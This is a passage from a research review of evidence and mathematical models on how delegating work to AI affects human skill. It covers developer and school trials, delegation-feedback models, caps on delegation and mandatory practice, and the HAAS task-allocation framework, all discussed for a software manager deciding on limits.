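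The AI group scored an average of 50 per cent and the group without AI 67 per cent, according to Lenharo. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice with errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors and had to solve them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six styles of use.

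| How developers used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
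| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own style. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more curious and might have scored well anyway. But the table shows why a participation share is a poor measure of learning. The AI wrote the code both for the people who scored 39 per cent and for those who scored 86 per cent, but only the higher scorers went on to question it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it gave developers more to do but made no noticeable difference to their quiz scores.

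The trial is limited because it lasted about an hour, the developers had no reason to care about Trio afterwards, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. The AI group was about as fast as the other group, and nobody lost an ability they had before, so the paper doesn't show that AI makes people "slower and dumber". Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that readers were treating it as proof of that.

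More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were beginners only at Trio. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The clinics' senior developers regularly have to learn new tools, so they too could miss out on learning them in the same way as the newcomer.

Two other experiments from 2026 tested whether people understand code that AI has written for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then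 had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they had started from better code.

Balepur and colleagues had no group without AI, so their results are about how much the AI does, which is close to the manager's actual choice. Among agent users, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better but did not produce better games. A manager who judged these students by their finished work could not have told who understood the code.

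*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well each of 35 participants understood two small pieces of code, one they had written alone and one they had written with an AI chatbot. The participants were students, academics and professional developers. The researchers planted errors in the code and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written alone, and finished 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

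Understanding one's own code is narrower than skill, since a good developer can be unfamiliar with a program and still learn it quickly. Smaller studies also have more mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, with 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension, though people who often checked the AI's work understood more. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

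### Learning in schools

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the largest of the well-known trials. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics without AI, with a chatbot that would supply answers, or with an AI tutor designed to guide them without giving the answer away. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor made no significant difference.

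The trial covered only four 90-minute sessions, so it does not show whether the chatbot group later caught up. The 17 per cent is a gap between groups of students, so it shows that the chatbot group learned less, not that students lost skills they already had. *The enrichment paradox* overlooks this distinction when it uses the exam result, along with the Polish detection rates, to estimate how quickly people forget skills. The exam result is a doubtful basis for predicting what will happen to experienced workers, because a student who never learned a method can't have forgotten it.

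Some evidence suggests that the harm can last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which used 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully account for. But the pattern is the same as in Bastani and colleagues' trial, which covered a much shorter period.

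### When people learn from AI

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from customer service. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 support agents at one firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer conversations. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the AI was down, agents who had been using it kept some of that gain. Less experienced agents had also started to communicate more like the firm's best agents.

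Outages are a weaker test than a randomised trial, and the study covers only one firm. But it is a field study of real employees, and its result is the opposite of what one would expect if relying on AI always eroded skill. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next customer. A student who copies an answer gets no such feedback. The clinics' newcomer could be in either position, depending on whether they test and revise the AI's code or just pass it on.

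AI that people use for practice can be better still, as with the physics tutor that Riva and colleagues cite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy, doing the communicating themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to lift an average person above about five in six of their peers.

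These tutors left the learner to do the exercise, but that does not guarantee extra learning. Students who used Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor did much better in practice but no better than the others in the exam. A worker with a deadline also has less reason than a student to choose an AI that withholds the answer.

### What workers report

Many workers worry about losing skills. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians worried that relying too much on AI would erode their skills. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.2 per cent of software practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge. The same proportion said that AI had significantly helped them learn, so many of them must have reported both effects.

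Developers' accounts differ partly because of what researchers ask them. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, a question that invites positive answers, and many described learning new skills. But most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning through reading, research, and trial and error. One doubted ever becoming as good at programming as someone who grew up without AI.

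None of this measures skill, and people can be poor judges of their own. Trifonov and Levit cite two studies with 698 participants in which AI improved accuracy on reasoning problems but people substantially overestimated how well they had done. Even when people notice that they are learning less, they may not change what they do. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users reported a weaker understanding of their code, but students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. So the manager can't count on developers to cut back on AI by themselves when they feel their skills slipping.

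### Would this justify limits for experienced workers?

Justifying a constraint on experienced workers requires evidence that they would otherwise lose a skill they have. Most of the studies followed beginners or ended too soon to show such a loss.

| Evidence | Time with AI or other automation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | More than ten years | Loss of an existing skill |
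| Airline pilots | Years | Some loss of cognitive skills, with no earlier test to confirm it |
| Polish doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | About three months | Less effort or different patients, possibly some loss of skill |
| Norwegian doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | About 70 to 310 examinations each | No large lasting loss |
| Fraction problems | Eleven problems | Less effort |
| Developers learning Trio (Shen and Tamkin) | Up to 35 minutes | Less learning |
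| High-school mathematics | Four 90-minute sessions | Less learning |
| Chinese secondary schools | Up to 30 months | Probably less learning |

The accountants and the pilots are the best evidence for a limit, although neither group used modern AI. The accountants had stopped doing certain tasks altogether, so their case is a reason to have experienced developers keep doing some of the work that uses a skill the team will need again, but it is little help in deciding how much.

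The Polish study gives a good reason to check how experienced people perform without AI, but not to reserve a particular share of the work for them. If the doctors lost skill, they did so while performing about 47 per cent of their examinations without AI, so the 40 per cent minimum human share in the manager's example would not have prevented the loss. If they were just less attentive, the hospital would need to deal with their attention.

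The case for limits is stronger when experienced people have to learn something new. If the clinics' team switches to a new database, even its best developer will be a beginner with it. The manager could require the developers to solve the first few problems themselves, or at least to explain the AI's solutions, and then relax the rule once they can work without help. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports such a temporary rule, although it can't show how long the rule should last.

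The field lacks research that follows experienced workers for years. Riva and colleagues note that the evidence on AI mostly covers individual performance over minutes to weeks. Gan and Gan describe a study that could fill this gap. Researchers would test people's expertise before introducing the AI, randomly choose which teams receive it first, and record how much each person practises. They would also periodically test how everyone performs without AI, for instance by planting errors in the work. Comparing teams over the same period would help to separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the difficulty of cases, which the Polish study could not do. If people practised less but did just as well without the AI, that would be evidence against needing a constraint on that task.

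## How can delegation that pays off now lead to lasting skill loss?

Delegating work to AI can start a loop in which a developer gets less practice and loses skill, the AI looks better by comparison, and the developer delegates more. No long studies of experienced workers have tested this, so researchers have built mathematical models of the loop, which give a rough idea of how strict a limit on delegation would have to be.

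### The loop in two equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who faces a stream of similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. The person's skill without AI, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance. The delegation level *p* is the fraction of tasks the AI does. The AI's own skill on the same scale, *a*, stays fixed. Skill changes at this rate:

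ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

The first term in the square brackets is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The second term is decay, which grows with delegation and with how much skill people have. *D* is the strength of decay relative to learning. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Delegation changes at this rate:

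dp/dt = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how far the person's work falls short of perfect, and (1 − a)² does the same for the AI. The person delegates more when the AI performs better than they do, and less when it performs worse. The constant *k* sets how quickly habits change. Huang and Vishnoi allow performance to include time and effort as well as accuracy, so an AI that saves time and effort could count as better than a developer who writes better code.

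The person in this model responds sensibly to results but never considers how delegating today affects next year's skill. By contrast, *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single task, where a worker who is poor at checking may rationally hand the task over without checking it, even though the employer ends up worse off. Nobody's skill changes in that model, so the right incentives would solve the problem immediately.

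### Two places to end up

Suppose first that the manager fixes the delegation level. Only the first equation then matters, and skill settles where learning balances decay:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Dp)

Huang and Vishnoi mostly use *D* = 2 in their illustrations. A developer who delegates half of the tasks then ends up with a skill of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. One who delegates 80 per cent ends up with 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6), or 0.11. Experts and beginners who delegate the same share of tasks end up at the same level.

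When people adjust their delegation to the results they see, the model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A person's starting skill and delegation determine which one they reach. The boundary between the starting points that lead to each outcome slopes upward, because a more skilled person can delegate more and still reach full skill. It passes through a tipping point where the person is as skilled as the AI and delegates a fraction (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *Da*) of the tasks, where *a* is the AI's skill. With *D* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, that is 33 per cent.

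Consider two newcomers with a skill of 0.4 who work with this AI. One starts by delegating 20 per cent of the tasks and the other 30 per cent. Solving the equations step by step with *k* = 3, another of the paper's default values, gives very different careers:

- The first newcomer's delegation creeps up to about 25 per cent. By then their skill has overtaken the AI's, so they delegate less and less and approach full skill.
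- The second newcomer's skill also rises at first, to about 0.43. But delegation rises faster, and skill then declines towards zero.

A manager who checked both of them early on would see two people improving.

If the AI's skill is 0.9 instead, the tipping point drops to about 5 per cent, and both newcomers end up with no skill. Because the boundary slopes upward, anyone else who is less skilled than the AI and delegates more than 5 per cent also ends up with none. A better AI outperforms people for longer as they learn, so they keep increasing their delegation when they would otherwise have started to cut back. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never rises at any skill level as the AI improves, so the low-skill region grows.

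The loss also takes longer to show when the AI is better. In the model, someone who starts out less skilled than the AI and uses it eventually performs worse than they would have without it, but this may not show until the point when they would have overtaken the AI by practising alone. A newcomer with a skill level of 0.4 who practises alone takes about 15 times as long to reach 0.9 as to reach 0.5.

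Even then, the difference in the finished work may be small, because a person who delegates everything produces work as good as the AI's. On the model's scale, where a person with no skill falls short by 1, an AI at 0.9 falls short by only 0.01. Most of the damage appears when the AI is unavailable.

### Making delegation less attractive

Huang and Vishnoi study three ways to move the boundary so that more people keep their skill. All three change how people decide to delegate rather than capping delegation.

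People could cut back on AI faster whenever they outperform it. This enlarges the high-skill region, but it only helps people who are already better than the AI. Everyone else still delegates more over time, as before, so the boundary for them stays where it was. The remedy therefore doesn't help newcomers, and it helps fewer people as AI improves.

An organisation could also add a penalty for delegating, for instance by making it less convenient or by rewarding practice. This has the same effect as making the AI less skilled, but the penalty has to be large when the AI is good. Making people treat an AI with a skill of 0.9 like one with a skill of 0.5 would take a penalty of 0.24, compared with the AI's actual shortfall of 0.01.

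Finally, a teacher could penalise AI-written work when they detect it. In the model, the AI's shortfall then counts as (1 − a), which is larger than the (1 − a)² used without the penalty. If detection is certain, people treat an AI at 0.9 like one at 0.68. This makes sense in a school, but the clinics' manager would be punishing developers for using a tool the company bought for them. The penalty also shrinks towards zero as the AI approaches perfection.

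### What a cap would do

The derivation below uses Huang and Vishnoi's equations to work out the effect of a cap on delegation, which their paper does not analyse.

Suppose the manager caps delegation at *c*. As long as the AI is better than a developer, the developer delegates more until reaching the cap. The developer's skill then moves towards (1 − c) / (1 − c + Dc), the same level as under fixed delegation. If that level is higher than the AI's skill, the developer overtakes the AI and then chooses to delegate less, and skill continues towards 1. If it is lower, the developer never overtakes the AI and stays at the cap.

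The critical cap is the one at which the two levels are equal:

c = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Da)

This is also the delegation level at the tipping point. With *D* = 2, it is 33 per cent for an AI at 0.5 and about 5 per cent for an AI at 0.9. A stricter cap lets skill recover fully, while a looser one only stops it from falling below a certain level. The table shows the eventual skill of a developer who starts out less skilled than the AI and would lose the skill entirely without a cap.

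| Cap on delegation | Long-run skill, AI at 0.5 | Long-run skill, AI at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A looser cap can do more for someone who is already better than the AI but delegates heavily, because delegating less may bring them back below the boundary.

The manager's invented limits from the start look quite different on this scale. If the AI may do two of the eight high-value tasks alone and developers do the other six by hand, delegation is at most 25 per cent. A minimum human share of 40 per cent allows the AI to do 60 per cent of the work, which leaves a skill of only 0.25. This comparison assumes that doing part of a task gives proportional practice, whereas the model covers only whole tasks, each done by either the person or the AI.

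The manager could lift a strict cap once the developer has overtaken the AI, because it no longer restricts them. A looser cap has to stay in place, because the developer would delegate more as soon as it was lifted. The looser cap's advantage is that the floor doesn't depend on how good the AI is, so a new version doesn't lower it.

Some of Huang and Vishnoi's variations change the floor but not the critical cap. If people learn from reading the AI's output, someone who delegates everything keeps some skill, and keeps half the AI's skill if this learning is as strong as decay. The critical cap stays the same because, in this model, someone exactly as good as the AI has nothing to learn from it. Overestimating the AI does change the critical cap. If people believe that an AI at 0.5 is at 0.9, they delegate as if it were, and only a 5 per cent cap would get them to full skill.

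All these percentages depend on *D*, which nobody has measured. If decay were a quarter as strong, with *D* = 0.5, the critical caps would be 67 and 18 per cent instead of 33 and 5. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate *D* from records of delegated tasks and regular tests taken without AI, but they illustrate the method only on synthetic data.

### Mandatory practice in a simulated population

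*The enrichment paradox* builds a similar loop for a population and tests a rule that resembles a cap. In the same letters as before, its equations are:

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δp̄]

People learn at rate α and forget at rate β. They can relearn a skill from nothing because of a small constant ε, set at 0.01. Delegation grows with the AI's lead over the person, at a rate set by γ, and with social pressure δ from the average delegation p̄ of everyone else. This pressure may lead people to delegate more even when they are better than the AI.

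The paper simulates 100 people for 200 steps. When the AI's skill is below 0.80, people's average skill stays above 0.80. Their average skill ends at 0.594 when the AI's skill is 0.85, at 0.162 when it is 0.90 and at 0.045 when it is 0.95. The paper puts the critical threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, and finds thresholds between 0.825 and 0.925 when other parameters vary.

This threshold depends partly on where the paper's simulated people start. They start with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. If someone started at 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent, the same equations without random noise would take them to full skill even with an AI at 0.90. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 0.85 as a safety limit for AI.

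The paper then requires people to do a fixed fraction of their tasks without the AI, which has a skill of 0.90. The last column compares the result with the starting skill of 0.8.

| Mandatory practice | Final skill | Starting skill kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 52% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 66% |

A 20 per cent practice mandate, or one AI-free day a week, preserves "92% more capability" than no mandate. This figure from the abstract is correct, but capability without a mandate is very low, and people under the 20 per cent mandate still lose more than 60 per cent of the skill they started with. The introduction's claim that this mandate preserves the majority of human capability is therefore wrong. The paper's charts mark 0.3 as the threshold for collapse and 0.5 as the threshold for resilience. The 20 per cent mandate barely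 exceeds the first, and only the 40 per cent mandate exceeds the second.

The first 10 percentage points of mandatory practice also add the least, 0.059, compared with 0.113 for the step from 20 to 30 per cent. If the simulation is right, a token amount of practice brings little benefit for the effort.

AI failures have much the same effect as a mandate, since a failure in the simulation makes everyone work without AI for one step. Skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it fails a quarter of the time. The paper calls this antifragility, or benefiting from disruption. But the benefit comes entirely from the practice, which a manager could instead schedule for a quiet week.

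The two models give different results for loose limits on delegation. In *The enrichment paradox*, if people delegate a fixed fraction p of their tasks, skill settles close to 1 − βp / (α(1 − p)), or close to zero if that is negative. With the paper's usual rates of learning (α = 0.05) and forgetting (β = 0.03), almost no skill remains once people delegate more than 62.5 per cent. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, the same ratio of forgetting to learning (*D* = 0.6) leaves a skill of 0.29 even at 80 per cent delegation. The simulated people in *The enrichment paradox* keep more skill than its formula implies, probably because the paper assumes that AI can do only about 70 per cent of their tasks. So a loose limit might preserve a little skill or almost none, depending on which equation describes forgetting better.

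### Where the numbers come from

*The enrichment paradox* describes its model as calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. For each field, the paper calculates a forgetting rate from one figure for the decline and one for the length of exposure. The Polish doctors' 21 per cent fall over 12 weeks, for example, gives a rate of 0.02 a week. As the paper acknowledges, this calculation always produces a perfect fit, because the model has one adjustable number and is fitted to one data point.

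A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves learning out. How much practice people need depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly they forget, and none of the four figures shows that. The rates in the simulations, 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, do not come from the four fields.

Some of the declines don't measure lost skill either. Besides the gap between two groups of mathematics students, the paper uses a study in which 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks. It treats this as a 38 per cent loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. Even if that assumption is right, a failure rate doesn't show how much skill the average pilot lost, because a small decline can push many people below a pass mark. For navigation, the paper turns a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30 per cent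 loss, but a correlation only shows how closely two things vary together and can't show how far either has fallen.

The paper's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The share of people using the internet stands in for delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But using the internet is not the same as delegating mathematics, and ChatGPT did not exist when students took the 2022 tests. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, including 17 points between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. According to the paper, the comparison can't establish causation, and the threshold is a hypothesis drawn from the model that has not been observed.

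### How lasting is the loss?

Both models describe a lasting loss, even though people in them can relearn. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, anyone with a little skill left returns to full skill if delegation stays at zero. *The enrichment paradox* claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Its supplement puts recovery from no skill to half skill at about 2,000 steps, but solving the paper's equation with its own values gives about 92, and another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 78. Under full delegation, skill also takes about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so relearning is not much slower than forgetting.

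In these models, the loss lasts because people keep delegating. Someone who has lost the skill does worse without the AI, so they have no immediate reason to stop. A manager could reverse the loss by requiring practice, but the team would do worse work while it relearned.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models whether people who depend on AI would return to working without it on their own, assuming that people copy colleagues who get better results. If everyone is an expert and nobody experiments at random, they take up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. Going back is harder because a person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and may resume using it before relearning enough for colleagues to copy them. With expert work worth 1, a fully dependent population returns only if AI-assisted work is worth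 less than 0.32, or less than 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold. Helping people relearn would therefore do more to bring about a return than slowing their skill loss.

Even a temporary advantage can have lasting effects. Lambiotte temporarily raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When the increase lasted 15 time units, none of the simulated populations remained dependent on AI afterward, but when it lasted 17, all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units is roughly four months.

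Recovery also depends on who holds the remaining skill. In one of Lambiotte's examples, a unit of skill held by someone who works without AI contributed about three times as much to the population's recovery as a unit held by an AI user, whose skill was still fading. The clinics' manager therefore shouldn't count an experienced developer who now delegates everything as a full reserve.

Lock-in is not inevitable, even in theory. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. If this effect is strong enough, the two stable outcomes disappear, and some people always find it worthwhile to work without AI. This might protect the skills of novelists or designers, but it is less likely to protect those of people who build booking software for clinics,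 which doesn't need to be original.

These models of how people choose are no better tested than the others. Lambiotte did not fit a model to data. Before modeling general reasoning ability in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

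### Moving people to other skills

One reply is that people can put the time they save into something else. Autor and Thompson make a version of this argument when they say that losing the simpler tasks can make the remaining work more expert. *The enrichment paradox* tests the idea in a simulation where people have two skills and limited time. If AI takes over the first skill and people do nothing with the time saved, that skill collapses and the second stays the same. If they put all the saved time into the second skill, the average of the two is slightly higher than before. But if AI is good at both, both skills collapse however people divide their time. The paper concludes that specialising delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

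This is a fair reply to anyone who expects there always to be another skill that AI lacks, but it does not address economists' argument from comparative advantage. According to that argument, even people who are worse than AI at everything should do the work where they are least far behind, because AI time spent on that work cannot be used for anything else. The simulated people do not take this into account and delegate whenever the AI is far enough ahead, so the collapse of both skills follows from how the paper defines their behaviour.

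For the clinics' team, though, the paper's assumption may be roughly true. Comparative advantage protects human work only if AI time is scarce, and an AI that costs €2 an hour is hardly scarce. The paper's average also counts a lost skill as a loss even when nobody needs it any more.

### When AI is as good as people or better

Once AI matches people, full delegation becomes harder to avoid in these models. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the boundary falls towards zero as the AI's skill approaches 1, so almost anyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything. The critical cap also falls to zero. In *The enrichment paradox*, once AI surpasses the best that people can do, full delegation is the only stable outcome, even for experts. Experts in Lambiotte's model also switch at that point, and they do not switch back if the AI merely loses its advantage.

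This case already applies to some skills. *The enrichment paradox* collects exam results in which GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, matches human experts in medicine and general knowledge, and newer models are stronger.

A temporary limit on delegation doesn't work if newcomers can never overtake the AI, because they will go back to delegating as soon as the limit ends. With a weaker AI, the manager could make newcomers practise until they overtook it and then let them choose, because they would have a reason to keep doing the work themselves. With the stronger AI, the manager would have to keep the limit permanently and decide how much skill is enough.

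Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation gives an idea of what that would take. To keep a skill at 0.7, developers would themselves have to do 82 per cent of the tasks that exercise it if *D* = 2, or 54 per cent if *D* = 0.5. Both figures are far above the one AI-free day a week that *The enrichment paradox* recommends.

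## How are minimum human participation and shared execution specified?

After deciding how much work people should keep, a manager still has to turn that decision into a rule that someone can check. The wording matters because people dividing work under pressure will tend to pick the easiest division the rule allows.

### What happens without a rule

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models an organisation that only minimises cost. The organisation can split a task between people and AI in any proportion, and people and AI each have a fixed cost per unit of work. If moving one per cent of the task from people to AI saves money, moving the next one per cent saves the same amount. The cheapest plan therefore gives the whole task to whichever costs less.

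At HAAS's rates of €50 an hour for a developer and €2 for the AI, and assuming that both need the same number of hours, an hour of work with a human share of *h* costs, in euros:

50*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 48*h*

Each extra 10 percentage points of human share adds €4.80 per hour of work. If the clinics' eight high-value tasks take ten hours each, the AI could do them all for €160, while a 40 per cent human share would raise the cost to €1,696. These figures assume that developers work as fast as the AI, which is generous to them. If a developer needed three hours for what the AI does in one, each extra 10 points would add €14.80 instead.

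Mistakes also cost money, so Banerjee and Singh add a risk cost for both the AI and the developer. The AI's risk cost covers unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damage to the organisation's reputation. If it is high enough, the developer becomes cheaper, but the switch is just as abrupt. When the AI's mistakes cost €47 an hour more than the developer's, the AI still gets the whole task, but at €49 the whole task goes to the developer.

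The paper's abstract mentions organisations that use both people and AI because the two differ in risk, even with no required minimum of human work. This can happen across tasks, with people doing the ones where AI is too risky. Within a single task, people and AI share the work only if their costs are exactly equal, a constraint requires it, or the total cost isn't simply the sum of their separate costs. The tasks that people keep because AI is risky aren't necessarily the ones that maintain their skills.

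If the organisation does set a minimum human share, and people cost more than the AI, Banerjee and Singh prove that the cheapest plan meets the minimum exactly. A manager who wants a 60 per cent human share should therefore set the minimum at 60, because a minimum of 40 would produce only 40. The cheapest plan also gives all of the human share to the lowest-paid person. Pay rises with skill in this model, so in the clinics' team the newcomer would get the practice they need, but the experienced developers would get no practice.

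In HAAS, for example, costs are not additive. Its simulation assumes a quality bonus for shared work and lets the person and the AI work partly in parallel, so a shared mode can be the best option even when no rule requires it.

An organisation that looks ahead may also choose to keep people partly involved. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm that considers only the current period involves a worker fully if they outperform the AI and not at all otherwise. A firm that also considers a second period wants some skill in reserve for when the AI fails, so it involves each worker just enough to reach a target.

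In the paper's illustration, skill runs from 0 to 1, and the AI fails 45 per cent of the time in the first period and 35 per cent in the second. The formula then gives a target of about 0.25. The firm fully involves workers who start below 0.22, partly involves those between 0.22 and 0.29, and leaves the rest without practice. If the AI instead fails 25 per cent of the time in the second period, the formula has the firm involve nobody. These parameters are only illustrative, but they show that a firm that plans ahead can still stop protecting skill while the AI fails this often.

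### How HAAS scores a task

HAAS is the most detailed attempt to write such limits into a system that allocates work. Pelechano and colleagues start by giving each task five scores between 0 and 1: repetitiveness (*r*), technical depth (*t*), creativity (*c*), ambiguity (*a*) and interaction with people (*i*). A weighted sum gives the task's AI affinity, meaning how well it suits an AI:

AI affinity = 0.35*r* + 0.25*t* + 0.20(1 − *c*) + 0.10(1 − *a*) + 0.10(1 − *i*)

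Here are five of the 25 software tasks in the framework's catalogue:

| Task | *r* | *t* | *c* | *a* | *i* | AI affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing stakeholders | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Finding the root cause of a fault | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Coding business rules | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Designing a programming interface | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
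| Generating standard code | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Pelechano and colleagues treat tasks that score below 0.45 as better suited to people and tasks that score 0.70 or above as better suited to AI. They based the weights in the score on earlier research on automation. Changing each weight by 30 per cent did not alter the ranking of the allocation strategies they compared, so the exact weights are less of a concern, but nobody has tested the scores in a real workplace.

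Technical depth raises a task's affinity for AI, but it also helps make the task high-value, and so worth keeping for people. If finding the root cause of a fault needed less expertise, lowering its depth from 0.85 to 0.35, its AI affinity would drop from 0.39 to 0.27. Pelechano and colleagues give depth a positive weight because current AI does well on well-structured technical work, but they advise organisations in safety-critical fields to treat the weight as a starting point.

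The two are compatible because affinity concerns who would do the task well today, while value concerns what people should still be able to do later. But allocating by affinity sends technically deep work towards the AI, so the retention constraint has to return some of it to people. Creative work needs less correction because creativity lowers affinity.

The paper gives no cut-off for "high" depth or creativity. With a cut-off of 0.70 on either score, three of the five tasks in the table are high-value, but with 0.75, only root-cause analysis is. A manager could therefore make a minimum human share much less demanding by raising the cut-off, without changing the percentage.

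### Rules first, then learning

HAAS allocates each task in two stages. A rule engine first narrows the choice of collaboration modes, and a learning algorithm then picks from what is left. The engine uses three types of rule:

- A hard assignment gives the task to a person alone or to the AI alone.
- A forced mode sets one way of sharing the task, such as supervised.
- An autonomy cap excludes autonomous work but leaves the other modes open.

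The engine checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first that matches. If a rule determines the assignment, the learning algorithm does not affect it.

Otherwise, a contextual bandit makes the choice. This algorithm tries different options, records how well each works for that kind of task, and gradually chooses the better ones more often. Its reward gives quality a weight of 0.30, time 0.20, cost 0.10 and the person's well-being 0.40. For the first three work cycles, a simple heuristic makes the choices so that the algorithm has data to learn from. After each task, HAAS simulates the result and updates the person's fatigue, trust in the AI and skill.

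Because the rules come first, the algorithm cannot choose a mode they exclude, however high the reward. A retention constraint written as a rule would be just as binding, so it matters which constraints are rules in HAAS.

### Five levels of governance

Pelechano and colleagues define five levels of strictness, from L0, which has no rules, to L4. From L1 up, HAAS applies an autonomy cap at "supervised" to any task that is too risky or has too small an "autonomy budget":

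autonomy budget = 0.45 × experience + 0.25 × process maturity + 0.30 × (1 − risk)

All inputs range from 0 to 1, and the risk score combines the task's complexity and criticality. The cap applies if the task fails either test.

| Level | Cap applies if risk is at least | Or if the budget is below | Further rules for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No cap | No cap | None |
| L1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | None |
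| L2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | None |
| L3 | 0.52 | 0.68 | Architecture design, code review and debugging must be supervised |
| L4 | 0.40 | 0.78 | People alone do requirements analysis and architecture design; testing and refactoring must be supervised |

A task with a risk of 0.55, experience of 0.6 and process maturity of 0.5 has a budget of 0.27 + 0.125 + 0.135 = 0.53. At L1 it passes both tests, so the AI may do it alone. At L2 the risk is still low enough, but the budget is below 0.58, so the cap applies. At L3 and L4 the task fails both tests.

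This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an AI with a task, but it protects skill poorly because more experience and better processes raise the budget. If experience in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.72, the cap at L2 would disappear. Oversight can reasonably loosen when an arrangement works well over time, but people who have spent years working this way may need practice more than they did at the start.

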